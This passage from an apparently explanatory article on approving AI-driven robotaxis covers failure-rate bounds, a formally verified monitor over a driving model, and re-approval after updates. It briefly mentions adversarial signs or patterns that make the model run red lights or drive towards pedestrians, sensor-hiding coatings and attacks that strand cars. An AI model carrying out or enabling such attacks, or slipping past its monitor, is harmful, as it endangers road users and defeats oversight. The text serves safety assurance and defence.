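| The monitor accepts an unsafe path although its measurements are right | Proof, including worst-case timing | Zero, under the proof's assumptions |
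| Lidar and radar miss the same road user | 100,000 hours of joint recordings | Once in 24,000 hours |
| The brakes or other road users perform worse than the proof assumes | 1 million hours of fleet data | Once in 240,000 hours |
| The car runs a red light or ignores right of way | 10,000 hours of test driving | Once in 2,400 hours |

If three bounds each have 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three are true is only 85%. The table therefore uses 98.3% confidence for each bound, which gives 95% overall and raises the 3 in the zero-failure bound to 4.1.

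Adding the rates gives a bound of one such failure in about 2,200 hours. Most of these failures would harm nobody. But even if only one in 1,000 killed someone, the bound on the death rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is higher than the American average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. The car's actual death rate may be far lower than the bound, but this evidence doesn't show that it is.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from red lights and right of way, so more work on the proof wouldn't help. With 100,000 hours of clean driving for those as well, the bound would fall to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The figure of one death per 1,000 failures would then need its own evidence.

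None of these rates applies under attack. The proof still covers road users whom the monitor detects, even if a sign fully controls the VLA's output. It doesn't rule out the VLA driving through a red light when the junction looks clear. To address that risk, the carmaker could check what the camera detects against a digitally signed message from the traffic light, and report how hard skilled outsiders tried to cause a violation.

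Another residual risk is that someone stops the cars on purpose. If the fallback leaves a car blocking a junction, remote staff may need to help, but the same attack or a network failure could make them unreachable. The UK has suggested that new requirements might cover how a car performs when expected remote support is unavailable, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Buying the VLA from a supplier makes some of this evidence harder to get. The UK is exploring whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every car. It lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible problems. The carmaker doesn't need the supplier's secrets to prove that the monitor works, but it needs the supplier's help to investigate missed red lights properly.

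### After an update or a new attack

A model update affects only some of the evidence. The roadside system's limits on messages, approvals and removals still hold, because their proofs don't depend on the model. One exception is the output filter, which engineers have to adapt and check again if the new model divides text into different tokens. They also need to measure the miss rate again, preferably on new incidents, because the developers may have used the old ones to improve the model.

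The proof about the robotaxi's monitor still holds if the format and timing of the VLA's proposals stay within the proof's assumptions. The 10,000 hours of evidence about traffic lights, however, come from the old model. Replaying recorded scenes can help engineers compare the two versions. Suppose that in 50,000 recorded approaches to traffic lights, the new model corrects 40 of the old one's errors but makes 10 new ones. It is better on average, but the engineers need to understand the 10 new failures, since an attacker might be able to reproduce one. In comments on the UN group's draft, Canada proposed including this kind of regression among the risks of AI.

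Regulators don't agree on which changes to AI software should require a new approval. In a discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval is subject to approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed instead to audit how the manufacturer manages AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that model updates wouldn't need re-approval.

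The Dutch proposal would make frequent safety fixes easier, but a good process can still produce a bad model. A reasonable compromise would make approval depend on which claims an update affects. The manufacturer could keep the proof about the monitor, repeat the traffic-light tests, and ask for approval again if the results fell short of limits agreed in advance.

A newly found attack also affects each claim differently. If someone finds a pattern that makes the VLA drive towards pedestrians, the monitor's proof still holds, so the carmaker has time to retrain. If someone finds a coating that hides a vehicle from both lidar and radar, the assumption about sensing is false, and the carmaker should restrict or suspend the service. A carmaker and its regulator can write these suspension rules before release, before anyone is under pressure to keep the cars running.

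Monitoring indicators of danger can reveal that a fleet is gradually becoming less safe, but it may not give much warning of an attack that works the first time, because the attack may not cause any near misses beforehand. The European Commission tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead had an "area under the curve" of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time.

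### How much proof to demand

Most regulators and developers rely on assurance cases followed by monitored deployment. The practical argument for this approach is strong, because nobody can write a complete specification of good driving, and human drivers would continue to kill and injure people during the wait for one. Waymo achieved its low crash rates without a formal proof of its generative model. A flexible rule can also accommodate unforeseen technology. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the UN regulation partly because it is technology neutral.

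Not all supporters of this approach think approval settles the matter. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

Researchers such as Shalev-Shwartz and Althoff want formal guarantees for critical functions because testing has limits. A proof about a monitor covers even attacks that nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. These researchers generally don't ask for a proof of the whole VLA, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept statistical evidence for the sensors.

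Critics worry that either kind of evidence can create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had badly underestimated the risk of fire. Most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Cullen and colleagues have a similar worry about mathematical certificates.

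These positions are more compatible than they seem, since a proof can be one piece of evidence in an assurance case. They differ on whether an authority should insist on a proof where one is feasible. It probably should for output filters, locks on road signs and the collision check in a monitor, because these programs are small, their specifications are fairly clear, and the proofs can remain valid when the model changes. For recognising a red light, requiring a proof would currently mean either a ban or a proof about something less useful, such as tiny changes to a few photographs.

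The lesson from the Nimrod applies to both kinds of evidence. An authority could pay an independent team to argue that the car is unsafe, with full access to the design and the right to publish its findings. The team should spend most of its time checking the assumptions, such as whether lidar and radar ever miss the same person.
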